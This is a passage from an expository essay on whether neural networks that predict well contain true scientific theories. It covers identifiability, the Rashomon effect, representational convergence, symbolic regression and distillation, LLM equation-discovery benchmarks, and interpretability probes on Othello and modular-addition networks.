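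An anti-realist could also use the parallel between theories and networks to argue against realism. AlphaFold 2 obviously doesn't have to contain an accurate account of hidden reality just because it predicts well, the anti-realist could say, and by the same reasoning neither does a successful theory. To resist this, a realist has to accept that networks that predict well do contain such an account, or find a relevant difference between networks and theories. One possible difference is that the best theories have predicted kinds of phenomena that nobody used in building them, whereas most networks are tested on cases that resemble their training data.

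### Two laws that produce the same orbit

How often a wrong model succeeds depends on the observations used to test it, and with some observations it always succeeds. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which an object moves around a fixed centre, at a distance r from it. Under one law, the object accelerates towards the centre at 1/r², as it would under gravity. Under the other, it accelerates at r, as if a stretched spring were pulling it. The units make both accelerations equal 1 at r = 1.

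The object starts at radius 1, moving sideways at speed 1. To stay on a circle it needs an inward acceleration of v²/r, which is 1. Both laws supply exactly that, so the object follows the same circle at the same speed under either one. A network could predict this orbit perfectly, but no recording of it, however long or precise, could show which law produced it. Both the right law and the wrong one predict the orbit correctly with probability 1, so by Bayes' theorem a correct prediction leaves the prior unchanged.

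Now release the object from rest at radius 2. Its inward acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring-like law. At time 0.4 it will be at a radius of about 1.98 in the first case and 1.84 in the second, a gap of 0.138. Suppose each reading of the radius has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The experimenter averages the readings from n releases and picks the law whose prediction is closer. The probability of picking the wrong one is

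error = Φ(−√n × gap / (2 × noise))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The 2 appears because the dividing line lies halfway between the two predictions, and the √n because averaging n readings divides the noise by √n. One release gives Φ(−0.69), an error of about 25%. Ten releases give Φ(−2.18), or about 1.5%. For the circular orbit the gap is zero, so the error stays at 50% for any number of repetitions.

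The choice of experiment also determines how much repetition it takes. Yuan and Liu calculated how many releases from rest would bring the error down to 1%:

| Release radius | Time of reading | Gap between predictions | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |

Some releases don't help distinguish the two laws. An object released from a radius of about 1.031 gives the same reading at time 0.6 under both laws, although its motion before then differs.

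A law is identifiable if the permitted observations are enough to single it out. Yuan and Liu prove a theorem about when this is possible. They assume that the class of possible laws and sensors is compact, which roughly means that, for any chosen precision, a finite number of cases can approximate all the others. They also assume that small changes in the law or sensor cause only small changes in the expected readings. Under these conditions, an experimenter with a large enough budget can recover the law to any desired accuracy, whichever law is true, exactly when every two different laws can be told apart by some permitted experiment.

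If two laws agree on every permitted experiment, they produce the same data, so a learner gives the same answer whichever law is true. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between the two laws. Its squared error is a quarter of the squared distance between them, and no amount of data or computing power can guarantee a smaller one.

The law can also be hard to identify when nobody knows how strongly a sensor responds to the quantity it measures. If one system moves twice as far as another under the same push, but its sensor is half as sensitive, both systems give the same readings. Pushing them in different ways won't reveal the difference, but a reading taken in a known reference state will.

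Recovering the law can also be possible but require a very large budget. Yuan and Liu consider a one-dimensional system whose law could be any function whose size and steepness are limited. Halving the typical error takes about 32 times the budget if the experimenter can only record the system's state, and 8 times if they can measure its rate of change directly. A network may also fail to find a law even when its data determine one, and this may have happened with the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits.

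### Many equally accurate models

Breiman called the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individual cases. Two models can even make identical predictions while relying most on different inputs.

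*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning for scientific discovery, distinguishes the Rashomon effect from a failure of identifiability. The Rashomon effect concerns how many models predict nearly as well as the best one, which depends on how much extra error people will tolerate. In a failure of identifiability, several mechanisms remain possible even after infinite data have fixed the best predictions exactly. This can happen when scientists can only measure the mechanism behind the data indirectly.

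D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that models with equivalent accuracy on held-out data can behave very differently in stress tests, and argued that such tests should decide which models people believe. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) extends this work by searching for the intervention that takes the fewest resources and for which two candidate models' predictions differ. For the two orbit laws, this intervention would be a well-chosen release.

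This also complicates attempts to find a theory by looking inside a network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models. Suppose researchers trained a network on the circular orbit and found an inverse-square law in it. They would have learned something about that network, but the next one they trained might contain the spring-like law and predict the orbit just as well.

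The effect also has an advantage. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes, very simple models predict about as well as complicated ones. People can then often choose a model they understand without losing accuracy. But they choose it for its simplicity, and its accuracy gives them no reason to think it describes the mechanism better than the other models do.

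### What agreement between networks shows

A no-miracles argument can also be based on agreement rather than accuracy. If separately trained networks could have learned many different pictures of a domain but all learned the same one, that might be evidence that the picture is right. It is evidence only to the extent that the networks would probably have learned different pictures if the shared one were wrong. Suppose a hundred networks of the same design learn from the circular orbit, and the design makes linear functions easy to learn. They might all learn the spring-like law, which is linear, even if the real force is gravity.

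In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested whether networks that could express many theories of motion would learn the same one. For each physical system, a network learns one quantity, S, that depends on position and velocity. A final layer shared by all the systems then calculates the acceleration from a weighted mixture of 172 terms, most of which involve derivatives of S. Physicists have two standard ways to calculate acceleration from a single quantity like S. Hamiltonian mechanics uses the sum of kinetic and potential energy, and Lagrangian mechanics uses kinetic energy minus potential energy.

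The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting values. They began with a weight on a spring, then added a pendulum, a gravitational orbit and several harder systems one at a time. On the spring problem, one network gave substantial weight to 42 terms when one would have been enough. Some networks did well on the early systems but failed when the next was added. As the number of systems grew, the networks relied on fewer terms. On the simplest systems, more than 90% of the networks learned something close to the Hamiltonian description, but on the harder ones they shifted towards the Lagrangian.

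Like the release from rest, the added systems exposed theories that fitted only the earlier cases. But some of the agreement came from the researchers' choices. They supplied the data as positions and velocities, which the Lagrangian method can use directly, while the Hamiltonian method generally needs a different set of variables. They also included the terms of the Lagrangian equation among the 172. Without those terms, the networks could not have agreed on that equation, and they might not have agreed at all.

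Most studies of convergence compare the internal activity of networks rather than their theories. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that the representations of increasingly capable networks become more alike because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, researchers give two networks the same objects and record the numbers each network computes for each object. One common measure lists an object's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of objects.

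Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the reported convergence was an artefact of network size. Networks that compute longer lists of numbers score higher on global measures even when the lists are unrelated. Networks with more layers offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match looks better by chance. To correct for both effects, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which object went with which, recalculated the scores, and counted only agreement beyond what shuffling produced.

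After this correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which objects were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that agreement on neighbours also continues to rise with network size.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take in a molecule as a string of text and others as the positions of its atoms, yet the two kinds had representations of small molecules that were similar to a significant degree. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the best model.

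The same study shows how much of this agreement depends on shared data and architecture. On materials like those in the training data, models with different architectures trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. On large molecules unlike the training data, models with similar architectures resembled each other instead. Nearly all the models predicted poorly on these molecules, yet their representations contained almost the same information. So networks' representations of a domain can be very similar even when all of them are poor.

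*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) tracked how forecasts take shape across the layers of three AI weather models. Some aspects of this process were more universal, while others depended on the architecture.

Astronomy allows a more demanding test, because different telescopes observe the same galaxies and astronomers have separate estimates of their properties. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models, most of which had not been developed for astronomy. It used linear probes to read three properties from the models' representations of galaxy images: mass, rate of star formation relative to mass, and redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. Larger models generally gave better results. Models that agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours in their representations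 also gave better results, but models with more global agreement did not. Shared training on galaxies can't explain this for most of the models, although shared training on ordinary photographs might explain some of it.

In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) treated 22 models as noisy views of one structure and combined their representations of galaxies. The combination did better than every individual model on 19 of 21 measures, and it improved as they added more varied architectures. We would expect these results if the architectures represent the same structure with different errors, but also if each model picks up different information.

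In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks that place the same galaxies near each other also encode physical quantities in the same way. They compared 36 models' representations of the same galaxies in different surveys. In all 139 comparisons, the neighbours matched more than expected by chance somewhere in the network, but the match was not stronger in larger models. They then trained a linear probe to predict redshift from a model's representations of one survey's images, and applied it to representations of another survey's images of the same galaxies. They scored the probe with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

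Within a single survey, the mean score was 0.50. Between a ground-based visible-light survey and an infrared survey by the James Webb Space Telescope, every score was negative (median −1.43), so guessing the average would have worked better. Two maps can show the same towns next to each other even if one has north at the top and the other has east. A rule such as "the higher on the page, the colder the town" would then work on only one of them.

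The test was strict because the researchers did not let the probe adjust to the second survey. Probes trained separately on each survey found redshift, so both sets of representations contained the information. But the models lacked a common way of encoding it, whereas mass in Newton's law means the same thing for a planet as for a comet.

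## How is a formula drawn out of data or out of a network?

Unlike the galaxy models, a formula can have symbols that keep the same meaning from one case to the next. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical formula that fits data or the outputs of a network. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts the numbers in it. Symbolic regression also searches over the form, so it can try sums, powers and cosines.

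People drew formulas out of data by hand long before computers. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives the examples of Kepler's third law, which Kepler found by looking for patterns in Tycho Brahe's observations, and Planck's law of radiation, which began as a formula fitted to data. An early program, BACON, rediscovered simple laws of physics from idealized data, and a later one, Eureqa, helped make the automated search for formulas practical for noisy measurements.

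### How the search works

Cranmer's program, PySR, stores each formula as a tree. The tree for a × √a, where a is a planet's mean distance from the Sun, has a multiplication sign at the top. One branch leads to a, and the other to a square root with a second a below it. The tree has four nodes, and PySR measures complexity by the number of nodes unless the user chooses another measure.

By default, the program starts with 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas and imitates natural selection. It draws 12 formulas from a population, usually picks the fittest, and copies it with a random mutation, such as a different operator, a slightly changed constant, or a new or missing branch. The copy replaces the oldest formula in the population rather than the worst, which helps keep the search from settling on one form too early. Occasionally the program instead swaps branches between two formulas,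 a step called crossover. After many such steps, it simplifies the algebra, adjusts the constants with a standard optimizer, and moves some formulas between populations.

Suppose a population contains the formula a × a. A mutation can turn the multiplication into a power, giving a^a. Another can replace the exponent with a constant, which the optimizer then adjusts. Crossover can instead replace one a in a × a with √a from another formula.

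PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. A formula on this list is on the Pareto front if every simpler one is less accurate.

### Four planets and two formulas

Venus, Earth, Mars and Jupiter are at mean distances of 0.723, 1, 1.524 and 5.203 from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance. They take 0.615, 1, 1.881 and 11.86 years to go around it. Two formulas for the period T are

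T = a^(3/2)

T = −0.0977 + 0.6745a + 0.4497a² − 0.02645a³

The power law is Kepler's third law, and the cubic polynomial fits all four points exactly, apart from rounding in its coefficients. The table adds two simpler candidates and shows what each formula predicts for Saturn and Uranus, whose actual periods are about 29.4 and 84.0 years.

| Formula | Nodes | Average error on the four planets (years) | Saturn | Uranus |
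|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 1.78 | 9.5 | 19.2 |
| T = a^(3/2) | 3 | 0.002 | 29.5 | 84.1 |
| T = −1.59 + 2.57a | 5 | 0.22 | 22.9 | 47.7 |
| cubic polynomial | 13 | 0 | 24.3 | −8.4 |

The straight line is not on the Pareto front, because the power law is both shorter and more accurate. The cubic is on it, and would win if only accuracy on the four planets counted. But it has four adjustable constants, so some cubic would fit exactly even if someone had shuffled the periods. The power law has only one, the exponent. Earth doesn't constrain it, since 1 to any power is 1, but Jupiter's period fixes it at about 1.4996. With nothing left to adjust, the formula then predicts the periods of Venus and Mars to within 0.001 years.

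The power law still has a small error, giving Jupiter a period of 11.868 years instead of 11.86. According to Newton's law of gravitation, a planet's own mass slightly shortens its period. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which lowers the prediction to 11.862 years. The cubic absorbs this difference into its coefficients, where nobody would notice it.

Programs need a rule for choosing one formula from the list. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) chose the formula for which the logarithm of the error fell most per unit of added complexity. Going from T = a to the power law adds two nodes and reduces the error by a factor of about 800. However, the rule would still choose the cubic here, because its error is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Whatever the scoring rule, the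 data must include more planets than the formula has constants.

### Using what people already know

Physical units rule out many formulas before the search begins. *An end-to-end strategy for recovering a free-form potential from a snapshot* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) uses a program that proposes only formulas whose units are consistent. For example, the program never takes the cosine of a length, and it adds a speed to a length divided by another quantity only if that quantity has units of time.

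Units can nearly settle the planetary problem on their own. Suppose the period depends only on the distance a, the Sun's mass M and the gravitational constant G. The units of a³/(GM) are seconds squared, and no other combination of the three gives a time, so

T = k √(a³/GM)

where k is a pure number that the data have to supply (it is 2π). But this works only for someone who already knows that G and M matter, which Kepler did not.

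Other programs build in different assumptions. AI Feynman, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, uses ideas from physics to break a problem into smaller ones, but Cranmer and colleagues note that it couldn't fit the constants their problems required. SINDy searches for equations that describe how a system changes over time. It selects a few terms from a library the user supplies and gives each a weight. The same approach applied to the planets would miss Kepler's law if the library contained a, a² and a³ but not a^(3/2).

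### Finding the variables

The best variables for a formula aren't always the ones people measure. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2020, first released in 2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues built a network called SciNet to look for better ones. One part compresses observations into a few numbers, and another answers questions about the system using only those numbers. When trained on simulated positions of a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency in one number and the damping in another, and left the rest unused.

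In another test, the researchers gave SciNet simulated angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and required its stored numbers to change by a constant amount at each step. SciNet stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, much as in Copernicus's system. The requirement almost guaranteed this result, because the simulated orbits were circular. In circular orbits, the angles seen from the Sun grow by the same amount every week, while Mars as seen from Earth sometimes appears to go backwards. The researchers recognized the stored variables because they knew what to compare them with, and they concede that it is still hard to get insight from an unfamiliar representation.

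### Fitting a formula to part of a network

Distillation combines a network with symbolic regression. Researchers train a network whose design divides the problem into parts, then search for a formula for each part. Cranmer and colleagues explain the benefit with the example of a formula that combines two functions, each with a billion candidates. A search on the raw data has to consider up to 10¹⁸ pairs. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, the program can search for them one at a time, among only two billion candidates in total.

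The researchers used graph networks, which treat each body as a node and compute a message for every pair of bodies. The network adds up the messages that reach a body and uses the total to predict its acceleration. This resembles adding up forces, but the messages don't have to represent forces. When each message consisted of 100 numbers, the most active of these had almost no linear relation to the true forces, with an R² of 0.004 for an inverse-square force in two dimensions. A training penalty that pushed most of the numbers towards zero raised this R² to 0.990, and symbolic regression could then recover force laws from the messages. The penalty didn't work for charged particles in two dimensions, where the R² was again 0.004. The researchers had to limit each message to two numbers to raise the R² to 0.947. They report that some of their searches did not recover the law.

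Their most original result was about dark matter, which clumps together in "halos". They took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and trained a network to predict how much denser than average the matter is at each one. The formula they extracted was

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

where δ is the excess density, M is the halo's mass, and the sum runs over neighbouring halos with masses Mⱼ at distances rⱼ. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a simple formula designed by hand. The comparison is a little generous, since the new formula has seven fitted constants and the old one has three. The halos also came from a simulation, so the formula summarizes what the simulated universe does.

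The researchers then removed the densest 20% of halos from the training data, repeated the procedure and got a formula of the same form. On the training data, the network was more accurate than the formula, with an error of 0.0634 against 0.0811. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.0892. The network did worse there for the same kind of reason as the cubic did at Uranus. It was flexible enough to fit the training cases closely without having the right form beyond them.

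### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied distillation to the orbits of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals and kept three more years for testing. The network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, but the orbits it predicted drifted from the true ones after several months.

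PySR then tested over a hundred million formulas against the forces inside the network. The one with the best balance of accuracy and complexity had the form of Newton's law of gravitation, and it predicted the orbits better than the network did. The network had also learned a mass for each body, with an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The least accurate masses belonged to bodies that hardly pull on any others, such as small moons. These masses barely affect the recorded motions, so their inaccuracy is a problem of identifiability and not a fault in the network.

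To build in Newton's second and third laws, the researchers made the network divide the total force on each body by an adjustable number and keep the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would treat all directions alike. They say that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions of this kind. Another reason for caution is that the positions came from NASA's Horizons system, which supplies orbits calculated from models that astronomers have fitted to observations, and those models already use gravitation. So the study shows that distillation can recover a law from a network when the law is in the data and the network has the right structure.

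### Newer tools and a less tidy case

In *SymTorch* (2026), Tan, Soubki and Cranmer turned distillation into a general tool. Their software records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part of a network, uses PySR to find formulas relating them, and can replace that part with a formula. The rest of the network can then continue training. The tool recovered the correct force in four simulated particle systems, whereas symbolic regression on the raw data failed.

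It also recovered exact solutions for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator from networks trained on only ten data points. But the training had penalized these networks for violating the governing equations, so the researchers already had the laws and were looking for their solutions.

A harder test used the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic. The researchers disguised one simulated trajectory by mixing its three variables into a much longer list of measurements. The network learned to compress the list, and SymTorch found formulas for the compressed variables. These formulas differed from the Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned different coordinates, but they traced the same two-lobed shape. Their predictions were also much more accurate than the network's, on average, across 200 new trajectories.

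The atomic nucleus is a more realistic case, because physicists have useful theories of it but no exact short formula. A nucleus with Z protons and N neutrons has A = Z + N particles, and its binding energy is the energy needed to pull them all apart. The standard approximate formula treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid:

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + pairing

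The terms stand for the drop's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, the lower stability of nuclei with unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, and the extra stability of paired particles.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict binding energies and other properties of up to 3,363 nuclei. The researchers looked for the main directions in which the networks' internal activity varied. One resembled the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern much like the correction from the nuclear shell model, which explains why nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. The networks received only Z, N and the quantity to predict, so this is better evidence of learned physics than a force recovered from a network with Newton's laws built in.

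The formula they extracted is less satisfying:

E = a₁(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + a₂ 0.97^N + b

With the fitted value of a₁, the leading part comes to about 7,900 keV per particle, so it acts roughly like the volume term. But it's hard to see what the sine could represent in a nucleus, and the researchers admit that their formula is less interpretable than the standard one. Their formula's typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the standard formula on the same data. That gap depends on the coefficients they used in the standard formula, since physicists fit those to data too. Symbolic regression without the network did considerably worse with the same number of constants.

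### Language models that search for equations

Large language models have changed the search for formulas, because they can propose formulas that suit the problem instead of mutating existing ones at random. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model reads a description of the variables and writes candidate equations as short programs. The cycle of proposing and scoring equations repeats up to 1,000 times.

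It is hard to tell how much of this is discovery, since the models were trained on the textbooks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks built on famous equations, and says equation discovery by language models is far from solved. One response is the benchmark LLM-SRBench, whose 239 problems include known equations rewritten to solve for a different variable and 128 problems that mix familiar terms with invented ones. A rewritten pendulum problem, for instance, might be to find the length in terms of the period.

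In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 118 problems from current research. When the models worked from real data, the best one, GPT-6, did about as well on average as the best published formulas. But a good fit was weak evidence that a formula made scientific sense. When two models were compared on the same problem, the better-fitting formula was also the more scientifically valid one only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear-physics problem predicted a peak that doesn't exist.

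In a second part of the test, the researchers added new terms to published laws and let the models query simulations that followed the altered versions. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the altered laws completely, but the average across models was about 12%. All 14 models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, but none found the added terms.

These problems still specified which variables to use. In *Unsatz* (2026), Ji, Wang and Sun withheld that information. They generated 80 artificial systems, and nine models had to choose experiments within a budget and work out how many hidden quantities there were and how everything interacted. In one system, for example, two populations competed only through two unmeasured resources. The tests used conditions outside the ordinary range, new interventions and much longer runs. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 systems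 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT solved 39 and Claude solved 31, while PySR, SINDy and seven other conventional methods together solved 14. The conventional methods couldn't choose their own experiments, but the datasets they received included the one GPT had collected.

Most failures came from the wrong structure rather than a lack of data. In 55% of them, the model's experiments had produced enough data to fit the true equations once someone supplied their form. Some models also failed as the cubic did. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its equations for one ecological system, which cut the error on its own data by 76% but raised the error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126, because the new equations let a population grow without limit.

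### What the formula leaves open

Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a formula is the true one. Ji and colleagues found that 224 of the 230 solutions that passed contained different terms from the true equations, and 25 of the 230 had a different number of hidden quantities. Some of these may be the same law in another form, while others may be different laws that the tests couldn't distinguish.

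Noise makes the problem worse. If astronomers could measure periods only to within 3%, any exponent between about 1.48 and 1.52 would fit the four planets. So would a formula of a different kind:

T = a(1 + 3.7a)/(3.7 + a)

This gives Uranus a period of 60 years instead of 84. The power law is much shorter, so a search would still select it, but only because of the built-in preference for short formulas and not because of the data. That preference has worked well in physics, but there is less reason to trust it for cells or economies.

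With distillation, the formula might also describe the network rather than nature. PySR fits the network's outputs, including its mistakes, which is how Vafa and colleagues could extract nonsensical force laws from a network that predicted orbits well. Even a striking pattern inside a network can come from its training. In the nuclear networks, the internal codes for successive numbers of protons or neutrons lay along a helix. When Kitouni and colleagues trained a network without the usual penalty on large parameters, the helix disappeared, although the network predicted about as well. Researchers therefore need to test a distilled formula against new observations of the domain, not just against the network.

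Finally, there may be no short formula to find. The formula for gravity outperformed the network it was extracted from because the law is short. The nuclear networks fitted their training data to within tens of keV, about a hundred times more closely than the formula extracted from them, though some of that accuracy was probably memorization. Tan and colleagues add that a short equation may exist only in variables nobody has measured. A search on the measured variables would then return a long equation or nothing useful, so a failed search doesn't show that a domain has no simple law.

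## How can one tell what a network uses inside?

A formula that matches a network's outputs may not describe how the network computes them, just as two people can do the same sum by different methods. Tests of behaviour, such as Vafa and colleagues' test of how a network learns new tasks, don't show how it computes them either. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find out whether the pendulum network uses energy, for example, they can check whether a probe can read energy from the activity, whether editing the activity changes the predicted swing as a change in energy would, and whether they can write out the network's whole procedure and test it.

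### Reading a quantity with a probe

The simplest probe is linear. To predict energy, it multiplies each of a layer's numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

energy ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the numbers the layer produces for one recording. The researcher leaves the network as it is, fits the w's and b on recordings with known energy, and tests the probe on others. For a quantity that comes in categories, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, the probe computes a score for each category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

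probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the whole list of numbers, b is a list with one number per category, and A is a table with one row of weights per category.

If the probe does well, the layer's activity contains information about the quantity, but so does the original recording, so the probe may be doing the calculation itself. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, for example, Bao (2026) searched the activity of DreamerV3, a network that predicts video frames, for a polynomial that stays constant while a pendulum swings. In six untrained copies of the network, the search returned quantities whose correlation with the pendulum's energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. The untrained copies' activity kept enough information about the pendulum's angle and speed for a flexible formula to reconstruct the energy.

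In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a safeguard while studying ELMo, a language network. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Nothing ELMo had learned about grammar could help with these labels, so a probe could only memorize them word by word. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

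| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes label parts of speech about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorize most of the random labels, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

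*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so pure memorization is the best strategy. A probe that is bad at memorizing could therefore score well on selectivity and still learn some of the grammar itself. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activity itself encodes the property. Even if it does, the later layers might not use that information, and a probe alone can't show whether they do.

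### Editing the board in an Othello network

An intervention can show what a network uses inside. The best-known example is a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained only on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated legal Othello games. A legal move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still just 0.02% when the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

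The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error of linear probes trained on a network with random parameters. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time when trained on the network's best layer, compared with 26% on the random network. Since the same kind of probe did so badly on the random network, the probe was probably not computing the board by itself.

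To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its activity partway through a calculation so that the probe read a different board, for instance with one disc changed from white to black. If the network's predictions depend on the encoded board, they should then match the legal moves on the edited board. The researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on that board, and counted wrong predictions and missed legal moves. Errors averaged 2.68 without the edit, because the predictions fitted the old board, and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to those boards, so its predictions must depend on something that functions as a board.

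Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a closely related code was linear. The network encodes a disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse itself at every move. For mine, yours and empty, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Editing the board also became simpler:

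new activity = old activity + α × (the probe's direction for "mine")

where α sets the strength of the push. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the earlier method. A probe that fails may only show that the researcher asked for the wrong quantity, as someone might who looked inside SciNet for the angle of Mars as seen from Earth.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the board. This does not fit the simple picture in which the network works out the board first and then uses it to find the moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions, with 0.112 errors on average, so they suggested that the network contains more than one circuit for finding moves.

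In 2024 another group tried to work out how the network gets from the moves to the board and from the board to the legal moves. They found a large collection of local rules. One is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The group also found 610 units that each detected, almost perfectly, some set of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Other units mainly tracked how many moves had been played. The group called this a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that the network also contained a single compact algorithm.

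So the network represents the state of the game but apparently not its rules, at least not as a person would state them. A person states the rule for flipping discs once and applies it everywhere, while the network has separate rules for different parts of the board. We would expect this under Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, but it may also result from the network's design. The obvious way to work out the board is to go through up to 60 moves in order and update the board after each one. The network has only eight layers, so it has to make many checks at the same time, and even a compact program would look like a mass of local checks if it ran that way.

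Later work supports the claim that the network encodes the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, cite replications with other architectures and training methods. They also trained networks on two games at once, ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe from the ordinary game could edit the variant's board nearly as well as the variant's own probe. The network therefore used one code for the board under both sets of rules, much as physicists can use positions and velocities with different laws of force. They also paired ordinary Othello with a copy in which the names of the squares were scrambled. The probes' directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a suitable rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

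### An exact algorithm for addition

A circuit analysis goes further by describing how the network uses what it encodes. The standard example is a network that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that its algorithm turns addition into rotation around a circle.

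Imagine a clock face with 113 hours, so that the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/113. Then 110 is at 350.4° and 5 is at 15.9°. Turning through both angles leads to 366.4°, which is the same position as 6.4°, and that is where 2 sits. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them according to the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

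cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

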